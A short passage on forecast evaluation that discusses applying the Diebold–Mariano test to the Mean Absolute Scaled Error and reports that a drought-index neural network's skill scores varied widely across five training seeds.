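Researchers can also apply the Diebold–Mariano test to MASE. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) shows that MASE meets the test's statistical requirements, while various other error measures do not. But the test assumes a reasonably long series of losses, so it is not very reliable when one or two events account for most of the total loss.

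Results also vary between training runs. When the same network was trained five times to predict the 12-month drought index three months ahead, with only the random seed changed, its skill scores against persistence ranged from −0.70 to +0.17. Training it only once could have produced either a clear failure or a modest success.
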